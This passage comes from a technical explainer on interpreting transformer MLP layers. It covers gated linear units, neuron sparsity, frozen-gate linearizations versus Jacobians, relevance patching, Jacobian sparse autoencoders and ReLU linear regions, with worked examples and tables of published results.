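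For path expansion, the product creates a problem of its own. Suppose one path supplies only the gate input of 2 and another supplies only the linear input of 3. Either path alone produces an output of 0, and together they produce 5.3, so the entire output is an interaction, just as with the AND neuron. In general, when the gate input is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it and the output is close to

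$$\Big(\sum_p g_p\Big)\Big(\sum_q \ell_q\Big) = \sum_{p}\sum_q g_p\,\ell_q,$$

where $g_p$ and $\ell_q$ are what paths $p$ and $q$ contribute to the two inputs. Thirteen paths into a neuron give 169 terms, one for each ordered pair. Attention scores expand into pairs in the same way. The weak interactions that Yan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small came from a plain GELU layer, so they are poor evidence about a GLU layer.

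The near-quadratic response appears in trained models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the extremely large activations of a few tokens in Llama 2 7B to a SwiGLU layer that works as a "directional quadratic amplifier". Each coordinate of the layer's output is approximately $x^T U_k x$, where $U_k$ is a matrix built from all three sets of weights. For a few coordinates, one direction dominates $U_k$, so the layer squares the input's component along that direction and multiplies it by a large number. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, also found such spikes in a small GPT model without GLUs, so gating isn't their only cause. The largest activation in that model's second layer was about 42 with ReLU, and in one training run it exceeded 1,000 with squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$.

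### The third matrix and the spread of SwiGLU

Dauphin and colleagues introduced GLUs in 2016 for convolutional language models, with the logistic function as $f$. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer put them into transformers and tried other choices of $f$. A GLU layer has three weight matrices where a plain MLP layer has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. With a residual stream of width 768, a plain layer with 3,072 neurons and a GLU layer with 2,048 both have 4,718,592 weights.

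Shazeer trained 12-layer encoder-decoder models to fill in missing stretches of text. They reached the following losses (lower is better):

| Function $f$ | Plain layer | GLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Logistic | – | 1.663 |
| None | – | 1.648 |

Swapping one activation function for another in a plain layer made almost no difference. Adding the product lowered perplexity by 3% to 5%, and even the product with no activation function did better than every plain layer. Each result comes from a single run, but the gains are several times larger than the variation Shazeer saw between repeated shorter runs. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons for the gains are still poorly understood.

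The original transformer used ReLU, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU. Later language models moved to GLUs. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the major families that adopted SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted GLU variant and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that the Qwen3 technical report specifies SwiGLU for the family's dense models. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU. Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP layer with many smaller MLPs and run only a few of them on each token (8 out of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B).

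One exception is Nemotron-H 8B, which mixes attention with other kinds of layer. It uses squared ReLU, according to *BitSparse* (2026). Squared ReLU is closely related to a GLU, since $\max(0,z)^2 = \max(0,z)\cdot z$ is what a ReGLU neuron computes when its gate and linear inputs are the same.

Shazeer's two-thirds adjustment is less common than SwiGLU itself. It reduces the traditional hidden width from four times the width of the residual stream to about 2.7 times. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) lists the dimensions of 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Only Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-14B are near that ratio, and the others range from 3.5 to 6, so the move to GLUs has not generally reduced the number of neurons researchers have to explain.

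### How many neurons are off

A neuron that outputs exactly zero on a given input adds nothing to the residual stream, so a researcher tracing that input can ignore every path through the neuron. ReLU models have many such neurons. In the small GPT model that Shvetsov and colleagues trained, 89% of pre-activations were negative, and ReLU set them all to zero. They prove that, under standard losses, the first steps of training tend to push the pre-activations of ReLU networks downward.

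With GELU, the same model had the same share of negative pre-activations, but its neurons turned them into small negative outputs. These can add up. If 2,700 neurons each output −0.1, and their output vectors have equal length and unrelated directions, their combined contribution is about as long as that of one neuron that outputs 5.2. Models can often do without these small outputs, though. Shvetsov and colleagues switched three image classifiers from GELU to ReLU and trained them for one more pass through the data. The share of zeros rose from 1.5–8% to 58–74%, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

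GLUs show the same contrast more sharply. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a GLU model with 1.5 billion parameters. With ReLU on the gate, 94.8% of gate values were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Many of the ReLU zeros came from dead neurons, whose gate weights had shrunk to almost nothing, leaving them useless for any input. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 911 of 5,632 neurons were active on an average token in another ReGLU model of about the same size.

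Counting exact zeros makes every SwiGLU neuron appear to matter, which overstates how many do. Szatkowski and colleagues instead set the smallest neuron outputs to zero and recorded how many they could remove while keeping 99% of a model's accuracy, averaged over nine tasks.

| Model | Function | Neurons off | Meaning of "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT, 124M | ReLU | 89.0% | Exactly zero |
| Small GPT, 124M | GELU | 89.3% | Negative pre-activation |
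| GLU model, 1.5B (Lomeli and colleagues) | ReGLU | 94.8% | Gate exactly zero |
| GLU model, 1.5B (Lomeli and colleagues) | SwiGLU | 0.0002% | Gate exactly zero |
| GLU model, 1.5B (Cetin and colleagues) | ReGLU | 84% | Exactly zero |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Squared ReLU | 92.7% | Exactly zero |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SwiGLU | 51.9% | Removable at 99% accuracy |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SwiGLU | 65.7% | Removable at 99% accuracy |
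| Gemma 3 27B | GEGLU | 74.1% | Removable at 99% accuracy |

The last three figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because they depend on the tasks and on the 99% threshold. Even so, about 6,900 neurons per layer remain on each token in Llama 3.1 8B, so two successive layers have about 48 million neuron-to-neuron paths, compared with 830,000 in the ReGLU model of Cetin and colleagues.

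Researchers also can't identify the important neurons by gate size alone. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed neurons by the size of the gate instead of the product of the gate and the linear input, they could remove only 28% in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron with a large gate may contribute almost nothing because its linear input is near zero, and a small gate may multiply a large linear input.

Cetin and colleagues trained sparser models by adding a mild penalty on the size of activations. The average fell below 30 active neurons per layer, which leaves fewer than 900 paths between two layers. Task accuracy barely changed, and the loss rose by less than 2%. Some tokens still activated several hundred neurons. Fragments of web addresses activated the fewest, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most.

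But ReLU models tend to predict text slightly worse. In the experiments of Lomeli and colleagues, perplexity was 4% higher with ReLU than with SiLU at 1.5 billion parameters and 7% higher at 3 billion. They closed most of this gap, reducing it to about 2% at 3 billion parameters, by choosing at random between the two functions for negative inputs during training and using only ReLU for the last 5% of steps. With this method, 88.5% of gate values in the smaller model were still zero.

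### What the weights of gated neurons show

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a GLU neuron has one input vector for its gate and another, the linear input vector, for the value that the gate multiplies. This makes it more like an attention head. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the gate, linear input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 models, ten with SwiGLU and two with GEGLU. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

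The gate and linear input vectors were mostly close to right angles, so most neurons read two different directions. This is weak evidence that training separated the two roles, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The similarity between linear input and output vectors is harder to attribute to chance. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of neurons had an output vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in absolute value to at least one of the vectors they read from. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached half. Random vectors of that dimension typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

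More than 80% of these neurons were what Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment neurons. Such a neuron reads a direction through its linear input vector and writes roughly the same direction, but only if an unrelated gate direction is present. For example, it might strengthen a prediction of the word "review" only when the model is predicting a verb. These neurons were the most common type in the early-middle layers of all 12 models. In the last layers, the typical output vector pointed slightly against the linear input vector, so neurons tended to remove what they read. Earlier research on GPT-2 had found such removal mostly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that GLU models are organized differently, but GPT-2 also differs from the 12 models in age, size and training data.

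A neuron's two input vectors can be orthogonal and still detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1), and a SwiGLU neuron with these input vectors has a large positive activation only when its input has a large positive dot product with both. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and suggest that it lets a neuron detect a concept more precisely than a single input vector would. In one OLMo-7B neuron, both input vectors detect whether the model is about to predict "well". The neuron's strongest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens was on "Oh", where the text continued with "well".

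Another neuron in the same model shows that the small negative values of SiLU can matter. Its weights suggest that it removes the prediction "again" from the residual stream, but on the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, it strengthens that prediction. The gate input is slightly negative there, so SiLU returns a small negative number and reverses the neuron's effect. Gerstner and Schütze chose examples from the last layers because they expected those to be easy to interpret, and did not test their interpretations by ablating the neurons. Even so, the arithmetic in this case shows that a SwiGLU neuron with a negative gate input cannot always be treated as off.

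## Linearizing an MLP at one input: frozen gates and Jacobians

A researcher who cares about only one input can replace a nonlinear MLP layer with either of two matrices. The frozen-gate map reproduces the layer's output at that input, and the Jacobian predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly. The two matrices are the same for a ReLU layer but differ for the GELU and SwiGLU layers of most language models, where they can even give opposite signs for an input's effect on a neuron's output.

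### Two matrices for one layer

Take a plain MLP layer and an input $x_0$, and let $z = W_{\text{in}}x_0 + b$ be the vector of pre-activations. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all multiply a pre-activation by a gate, so $f(z) = z\,g(z)$. If $D_g$ is the diagonal matrix of the gates at $x_0$, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_0) = W_{\text{out}} D_g W_{\text{in}}\, x_0 + W_{\text{out}} D_g\, b.$$

The frozen-gate map is the matrix $F = W_{\text{out}} D_g W_{\text{in}}$, and the second term is a constant that comes from the biases. The Jacobian has the same form, with the slope of the activation function in place of the gate:

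$$J = W_{\text{out}} D_{f'} W_{\text{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x_0 + \delta) \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x_0) + J\delta.$$

By the product rule, $f'(z) = g(z) + z\,g'(z)$. The slope differs from the gate by $z\,g'(z)$, which is the contribution from the gate changing with the pre-activation.

| Function | Gate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 if $z>0$, otherwise 0 | 1 if $z>0$, otherwise 0 |
| GELU | $\Phi(z)$ | $\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$ |
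| SiLU | $\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$ |

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. A ReLU gate changes only when the pre-activation crosses zero, so $F = J$. If the layer also has no biases, multiplying the input by the Jacobian gives the layer's exact output. With biases, $F$ and $J$ are still equal, but multiplying the input by this matrix alone no longer gives the output. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 3$, but its slope times its input is 3. The difference of −1 is the bias, which can't be attributed to any input.

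### Where the gate and the slope disagree

At $z = -1$, GELU's gate is $\Phi(-1) = 0.159$, and its slope is $0.159 - 0.242 = -0.083$. A path that increases $z$ therefore raises the neuron's output in the frozen-gate linearization but lowers it in the one that uses the slope.

The slope and the gate are accurate for different changes. Raising $z$ from −1 to −0.9 takes the output from −0.159 to −0.166, a change of −0.007. The slope predicts −0.008, which is close, while the gate predicts +0.016, which has the wrong sign. Removing the neuron's input altogether takes $z$ from −1 to 0 and the output from −0.159 to 0. The gate predicts this change of +0.159 exactly, while the slope predicts −0.083.

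The gate does well on the second test because it is an average of slopes:

$$g(z) = \frac{f(z)}{z} = \frac{1}{z}\int_0^z f'(t)\,dt.$$

The frozen gate averages the activation function's slope from zero to the current pre-activation, while the Jacobian uses only the slope at the current pre-activation. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages a model's gradient over steps between a baseline and the real input, computes such an average numerically. For one plain layer without biases and a baseline of zero, it gives the frozen-gate map.

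| $z$ | GELU gate | GELU slope | SiLU gate | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The signs conflict for every pre-activation below about −0.75 with GELU and −1.28 with SiLU. This is not rare, since 89% of pre-activations were negative in the small GELU model that Shvetsov and colleagues trained. But the values involved are small, so the conflict matters mainly when the effects of many such neurons add up.

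Neither matrix is accurate for a large change that moves a neuron's input $z$ across zero. If $z$ falls from 2 to −2, GELU's output falls by 2.0, but the gate predicts a fall of 3.9 and the slope predicts 4.3.

### Gated units and the half rule

For a SwiGLU neuron, "freezing the gate" can mean several things. Let $w$ be the gate vector and $v$ the linear input vector, so that the neuron receives $p = w^T x$ and $q = v^T x$ and outputs

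$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(p)\,q = \sigma(p)\,p\,q.$$

Its gradient has one term for each branch:

$$\nabla h = \mathrm{SiLU}'(p)\,q\,w + \mathrm{SiLU}(p)\,v.$$

One way to freeze the neuron is to hold the whole activated branch $\mathrm{SiLU}(p)$ constant. The resulting expression is linear in $x$ and reproduces the output, but it attributes the entire output to the inputs that fed $q$. Holding $\sigma(p)$ and $q$ constant instead is just as exact, but attributes the entire output to the inputs that fed $p$.

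Holding only the logistic factor $\sigma(p)$ constant treats the branches alike. It leaves a product of two linear readings, however, and a product is not linear. The gradient of $\sigma p q$ with $\sigma$ fixed is $\sigma(q\,w + p\,v)$, and multiplying this by the input gives

$$\sigma\,(q\,w^T x + p\,v^T x) = 2\,\sigma p q = 2h.$$

The output appears twice, once through each branch. Arora and colleagues also derive this from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If doubling the input multiplies a function by $2^k$, then the function's gradient times its input equals $k$ times its value. A ReLU layer without biases has $k = 1$, so its Jacobian times the input equals its output. The product of the two branches has $k = 2$, so its Jacobian times the input equals twice its output.

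The half rule divides the gradient by two wherever a model multiplies two branches. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for explaining a classifier's output. The method passes the output score backward through a network, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs so that the total stays the same. Without the half rule, a path's contribution would double at every gated layer, so the contribution of a path through ten of them would be multiplied by 1,024.

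If one path supplies the gate input of 2 and another supplies the linear input of 3, the SwiGLU neuron from the previous section outputs 5.28.

| Method | Credit to the gate path | Credit to the linear path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient times input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Activated branch frozen | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Logistic factor frozen | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Logistic factor frozen, half rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

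The half rule restores the total, but 2.64 isn't the effect of removing either path. Each removal costs the full 5.28, because the output is entirely an interaction, and an equal split is a convention for sharing it out. (It is also what integrated gradients would give for the frozen product, since the gradient grows in proportion along the way from zero and averages half its final value.)

### Relevance patching

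Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested whether such rules improve estimates of which parts of a model matter. The standard against which they measured is activation patching, which swaps one component's activation for the one it has on a different prompt, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in the output. It needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If $n$ is a component's activation and $L$ is the score of interest, the estimate is

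$$\big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the first factor and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Each part of a transformer has its own rule:

| Part of the model | Rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | LN-rule | Hold the divisor constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Identity rule | Hold $\Phi(z)$ or $\sigma(z)$ constant |
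| Multiplication by a matrix | 0-rule | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Attention | AH-rule | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two branches | Half rule | Halve the gradient |

Some variants of the rule for matrices suppress noise or favour positive contributions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the 0-rule and left out the attention rule, so attention kept its ordinary gradient. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have no gated units, RelP therefore differed from attribution patching only in how it treated the normalization divisor and the gates of the MLP neurons.

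They ran both methods on 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving something to another, where the model has to name the recipient. In the second prompt of each pair the two names trade places. For the outputs of MLP layers, the correlations with activation patching were as follows (1 is perfect agreement):

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
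| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP outperforms the gradient even though its coefficients are not exact derivatives. Swapping an activation is a large change, and a gate can approximate its effect better than the slope at one point because the gate averages slopes over a wide range of inputs.

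Normalization could explain the gain instead, but Baroni and colleagues' experiment removing it from GPT-2 counts against this. The frozen GELU gates are therefore the likelier source of most of RelP's advantage, although nobody has yet applied the two rules separately in the same experiment.

RelP improved less on attribution patching for attention outputs, where attribution patching was already accurate in most models. In GPT-2 small, RelP's correlation was slightly lower than attribution patching's, at 0.962 against 0.979. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, RelP's correlations were weak for every kind of component, between 0.55 and 0.62. Correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale, so a method could get every effect wrong by the same factor and still score 1.

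On another benchmark, RelP did no better than a method based on ordinary gradients. Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP concurrently, applied both methods to circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1. With either method, the circuits' faithfulness differed from 1 by an average of 0.08 across circuit sizes and five tasks. RelP seems to help more with smaller components. It let them find small circuits of individual neurons, and on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M it produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using one backward pass instead of ten.

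### A whole language model as one matrix per token

With every nonlinear factor frozen, even a complete language model turns into a linear map. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. He froze the normalization divisors, the attention weights and, in SwiGLU layers, the whole activated branch. Differentiating the model with these parts held constant gives what he calls the detached Jacobian, which is a frozen-gate map for the entire network. If $x_0, \dots, x_k$ are the embeddings of the input tokens, the vector from which the model predicts the next token is

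$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J^{+}_i\, x_i.$$

Each input token has its own matrix, which is 3,072 by 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B. Many open-weight models have no biases, so their linearizations need no constant term.

The sum differed from the model's output by about a millionth of the output's spread in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian times the input did not come close to reproducing the output.

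This precision is a check on the code, not a discovery about language models. Repeating a calculation with every factor recorded from the first run must give the same answer, and the remaining error grows with lower-precision arithmetic, as rounding error would. Golden is clear that the match holds only at the input that supplied the frozen values, not at nearby inputs. The title is therefore misleading, because "locally linear" normally describes a function that is close to linear around a point.

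Matching one output also constrains a matrix only weakly. For a single token in Llama 3.2 3B, it gives 3,072 equations for about 9.4 million entries. The matrix $y\,x^T/\lVert x\rVert^2$ satisfies them too, although it contains only the model's input and output. Freezing the other branch of each SwiGLU layer would give another exact map.

The structure of the matrices is more informative. Golden used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one". The strongest input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to some tokens with no clear connection to the sentence. These readings depend on which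 branch Golden froze, and he did not compare them with readings from another choice.

### How far a Jacobian holds

The Jacobian makes predictions about other inputs, so its range can be measured. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, did so for complete transformer layers, attention and MLP together, in work mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They scaled the vector that one layer adds to the residual stream by a factor $1 + \alpha$ and compared the next layer's real response with the Jacobian's prediction. If $a$ is the added vector and $B$ is the next layer's output as a function of the stream $x$, the error is

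$$\frac{\lVert B(x + \alpha a) - B(x) - \alpha J a\rVert}{\lVert B(x + \alpha a) - B(x)\rVert}.$$

Over 46 randomly chosen Jacobians, the relative error was about 5% for $\alpha$ between −0.1 and 0.1. This is a demanding measure because it divides by the change in the output rather than the output itself.

A 10% change in one layer's contribution is small, though, compared with the changes circuit research usually makes. Ablating the layer to zero corresponds to $\alpha = -1$. If the error comes mostly from curvature, the relative error grows in proportion to $|\alpha|$ and would reach about 50% of the real change under ablation. Patrawala and colleagues also tested only one direction of change for each Jacobian, so the error could exceed 5% in other directions.

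Within that range, the Jacobian showed that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. A frozen-gate map would not be suited to show this. Patrawala and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, $\tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^T)$, which measure how strongly the layer opposes or reinforces a small addition along each of a set of directions. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels the addition. For the 50 directions along which the previous layer's output was largest, which together held at least 15% of its variance, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5. So the next layer seems to delete some parts of what it receives and amplify others, and comparisons of the separate outputs suggest that the MLP layers do most of the deleting.

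An eigenvalue of −1 applies to a small addition along a direction and doesn't prove that the layer cancels everything already there. A further experiment by Patrawala and colleagues makes that fuller cancellation plausible. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to double, the next layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly. But they measured opposition by the cosine similarity of two vectors, a single number that can vary more regularly than the vectors' 4,096 coordinates.

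If a layer were linear, its Jacobian would be the same on every input. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They scored how much the strongest output directions of two Jacobians overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was more even across layers, and about 0.5 in the middle.

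Those figures suggest that the same few directions dominate a layer's response on many inputs, which is enough to steer a model with Jacobians computed in advance. They don't show that the rest of the Jacobian stays the same from input to input. The blocks also include attention and the direct path around each layer, so the score doesn't measure the MLP alone.

### Training features with a sparse Jacobian

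A Jacobian between residual stream coordinates is hard to interpret because single coordinates rarely have a clear meaning. Expressing it in terms of features can make it easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and these directions often match recognizable properties of the text. With one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, each entry of the Jacobian measures how much a small change in one input feature changes one output feature.

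Ordinary SAEs give a dense table, in which nearly every active input feature affects nearly every active output feature a little. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the two SAEs together and penalized this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors in reconstructing the layer's input $x$ and output $y$. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. This penalty favors keeping a few large connections and shrinking the rest. Each SAE keeps only its $k$ strongest features on each token, with $k = 32$ in most experiments.

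The obvious difficulty is size. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But features that are off on a token contribute no entries, which leaves $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$, a million times fewer. And for a plain MLP layer the chain rule gives those entries directly:

$$J = \big(E_y W_{\text{out}}\big)\, D_{f'}\, \big(W_{\text{in}} D_x\big).$$

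Here $D_x$ holds the directions of the active input features, and $E_y$ holds the vectors that the output SAE uses to detect its active features. Every factor except the diagonal matrix of slopes consists of fixed weights. Training a pair took 72 minutes on Pythia-70M, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two. *SCALAR* (2025), a later benchmark of how sparsely SAE features interact, uses the same formula.

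The penalty removed most of the large entries. With a moderate $\lambda$ (0.5 for Pythia-410M), the SAEs rebuilt the activations almost as well as ordinary ones, and their features were about as easy to interpret. In one strongly connected pair, both features respond to fragments such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t", and the slope between them is about 0.4. Farnik and colleagues also checked that the penalty hadn't simply made all entries smaller. The largest ones kept roughly their size while the total shrank.

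They then repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. This control matters because earlier research had found that features from ordinary SAEs score about as well for interpretability on random transformers as on trained ones. The Jacobians did differ between the two. Over 10 million tokens at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the trained model had markedly fewer large entries among the 1,024 than the random one, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs. The penalty also reduced the number of large entries much more in the trained model.

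Farnik and colleagues conclude that training produces sparse computation. But training also tends to push most pre-activations below zero, where GELU's slope is small, whereas in a random network they fall evenly on both sides. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference, because a layer with fewer responsive neurons has fewer strong connections whatever its features are. It can't easily explain why the penalty worked so much better on the trained model, however, so some of the sparsity probably reflects what the model learned.

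A sparse Jacobian would mean little if it were accurate only for tiny changes. To test larger changes, the researchers subtracted 1 from the strength of an active input feature (the median strength was 2.5). For 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. Among 10,000 pairs examined more closely, the output feature was a linear function of the input feature in 88% of cases. In another 10% it was flat up to a threshold and linear beyond it, and the remaining 2% fitted neither description.

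This is the best evidence so far that MLP layers behave linearly over useful distances, but it comes from changing one input feature at a time. The product $ab$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, yet it consists entirely of interaction. A layer could therefore pass this test and still compute thousands of ANDs or products when features change together. Many of the 88% may also be nearly flat lines, since most entries of a sparse Jacobian are close to zero.

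The slopes vary between inputs. In one layer from each of three Pythia models, the size of the slope for a given pair of features varied from token to token by about 23% to 34% of its average. The connections are therefore fairly stable but far from constant. The true variation may be larger, because half the pairs occurred on at most two to six tokens.

Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP layer at a time and, so far, only layers without gated linear units (GLUs). Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to GLUs to be easy. The gradient of a SwiGLU neuron has two terms instead of one, so the formula needs one more product of matrices. The harder problem is that the neuron's slopes depend on both branches and may vary more between inputs.

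### What frozen gates leave unexplained

The main objection to all frozen-gate maps is that they take the gates as given. The two-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$. At $x = 3$ its frozen-gate map is multiplication by 1, and at $x = -3$ it is multiplication by −1. Both are exact, but neither includes the rule that the sign of $x$ determines which map applies, which is what makes the function an absolute value.

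Golden's matrices show the same thing on a larger scale. Every prompt for Llama 3.2 3B begins with the same start token, which has the same embedding each time. The matrix that multiplies this embedding still changes from prompt to prompt, because the frozen values depend on all the other tokens. The matrix already includes the results of whatever the model computed from those tokens to set its gates, so a reader can't see that computation in the linear map.

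The omission is easier to describe for gated units. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a conditional enrichment neuron, which strengthens the prediction "review" only when the model is predicting a verb. Freezing the activated branch leaves a linear map from "review" to more "review", without the verb condition. The half rule gives the condition half the credit, so it at least appears among the causes, but a sum of contributions can't express that the neuron strengthens "review" only when the condition holds.

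A partial answer is to explain gates in the same way as outputs. A neuron's pre-activation still expands into paths, so a researcher can list what pushed it above or below zero, such as A's +3 in the two-token model. This is simpler than explaining an attention weight. But each layer has thousands of gates for every token, and each contribution to a gate depends on gates in earlier layers.

Leaving the gates unexplained matters more when the inputs differ more. RelP holds the MLP gates at their values on one prompt and still predicts the effect of patching in activations from another, with correlations above 0.94 for MLP outputs in seven of eight models. Explaining the gates would add little to an account of which components matter when two names are swapped. But those prompts share every word except the names, so most gates probably barely change. There is no reason to expect a map frozen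 on "John gave a drink to" to work on a line of computer code.

In a ReLU layer, the frozen-gate map does not change until some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, so each map holds for a whole region of inputs. The map's value as an explanation depends on how large that region is.

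## Linear regions and activation patterns

The inputs that share one frozen-gate map in a ReLU network form a linear region. A list of every region with its map would describe the network completely, including when each map applies, which a single frozen map leaves out. But the inputs to even a small trained network can fall into almost as many regions as there are inputs, so the list explains little unless researchers can sort the regions into far fewer groups. Researchers have tried this and found some structure, but no short description of an MLP layer.

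### Three neurons in two dimensions

Take a layer with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and three neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3.$$

The third neuron is the AND neuron from earlier. When $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each neuron's pre-activation is zero along a straight line, and the neuron is on for inputs on one side of the line and off for inputs on the other. Here the lines are the two axes and the diagonal through (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together they cut the plane into seven regions:

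| Neurons on | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | $x>0,\ y>0,\ x+y<1$ | $x+y$ |
| All three | $x>0,\ y>0,\ x+y>1$ | $2-x-y$ |
| First only | $x>0,\ y<0,\ x+y<1$ | $x$ |
| First and third | $x>0,\ y<0,\ x+y>1$ | $2-x-2y$ |
| Second only | $x<0,\ y>0,\ x+y<1$ | $y$ |
| Second and third | $x<0,\ y>0,\ x+y>1$ | $2-2x-y$ |
| None | $x<0,\ y<0$ | $0$ |

In the triangle between the axes and the diagonal, the third neuron is off and the output is $x+y$. Beyond the diagonal, the neuron turns on and subtracts $2(x+y-1)$, which leaves $2-x-y$. Both formulas give 1 on the diagonal, so the output doesn't jump there, but its slopes change sign. An eighth activation pattern, with only the third neuron on, has no region because two negative numbers can't add up to more than 1.

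Fixing the activation pattern imposes one linear inequality per neuron, each restricting the inputs to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, a possibly unbounded region with flat sides and no dents.

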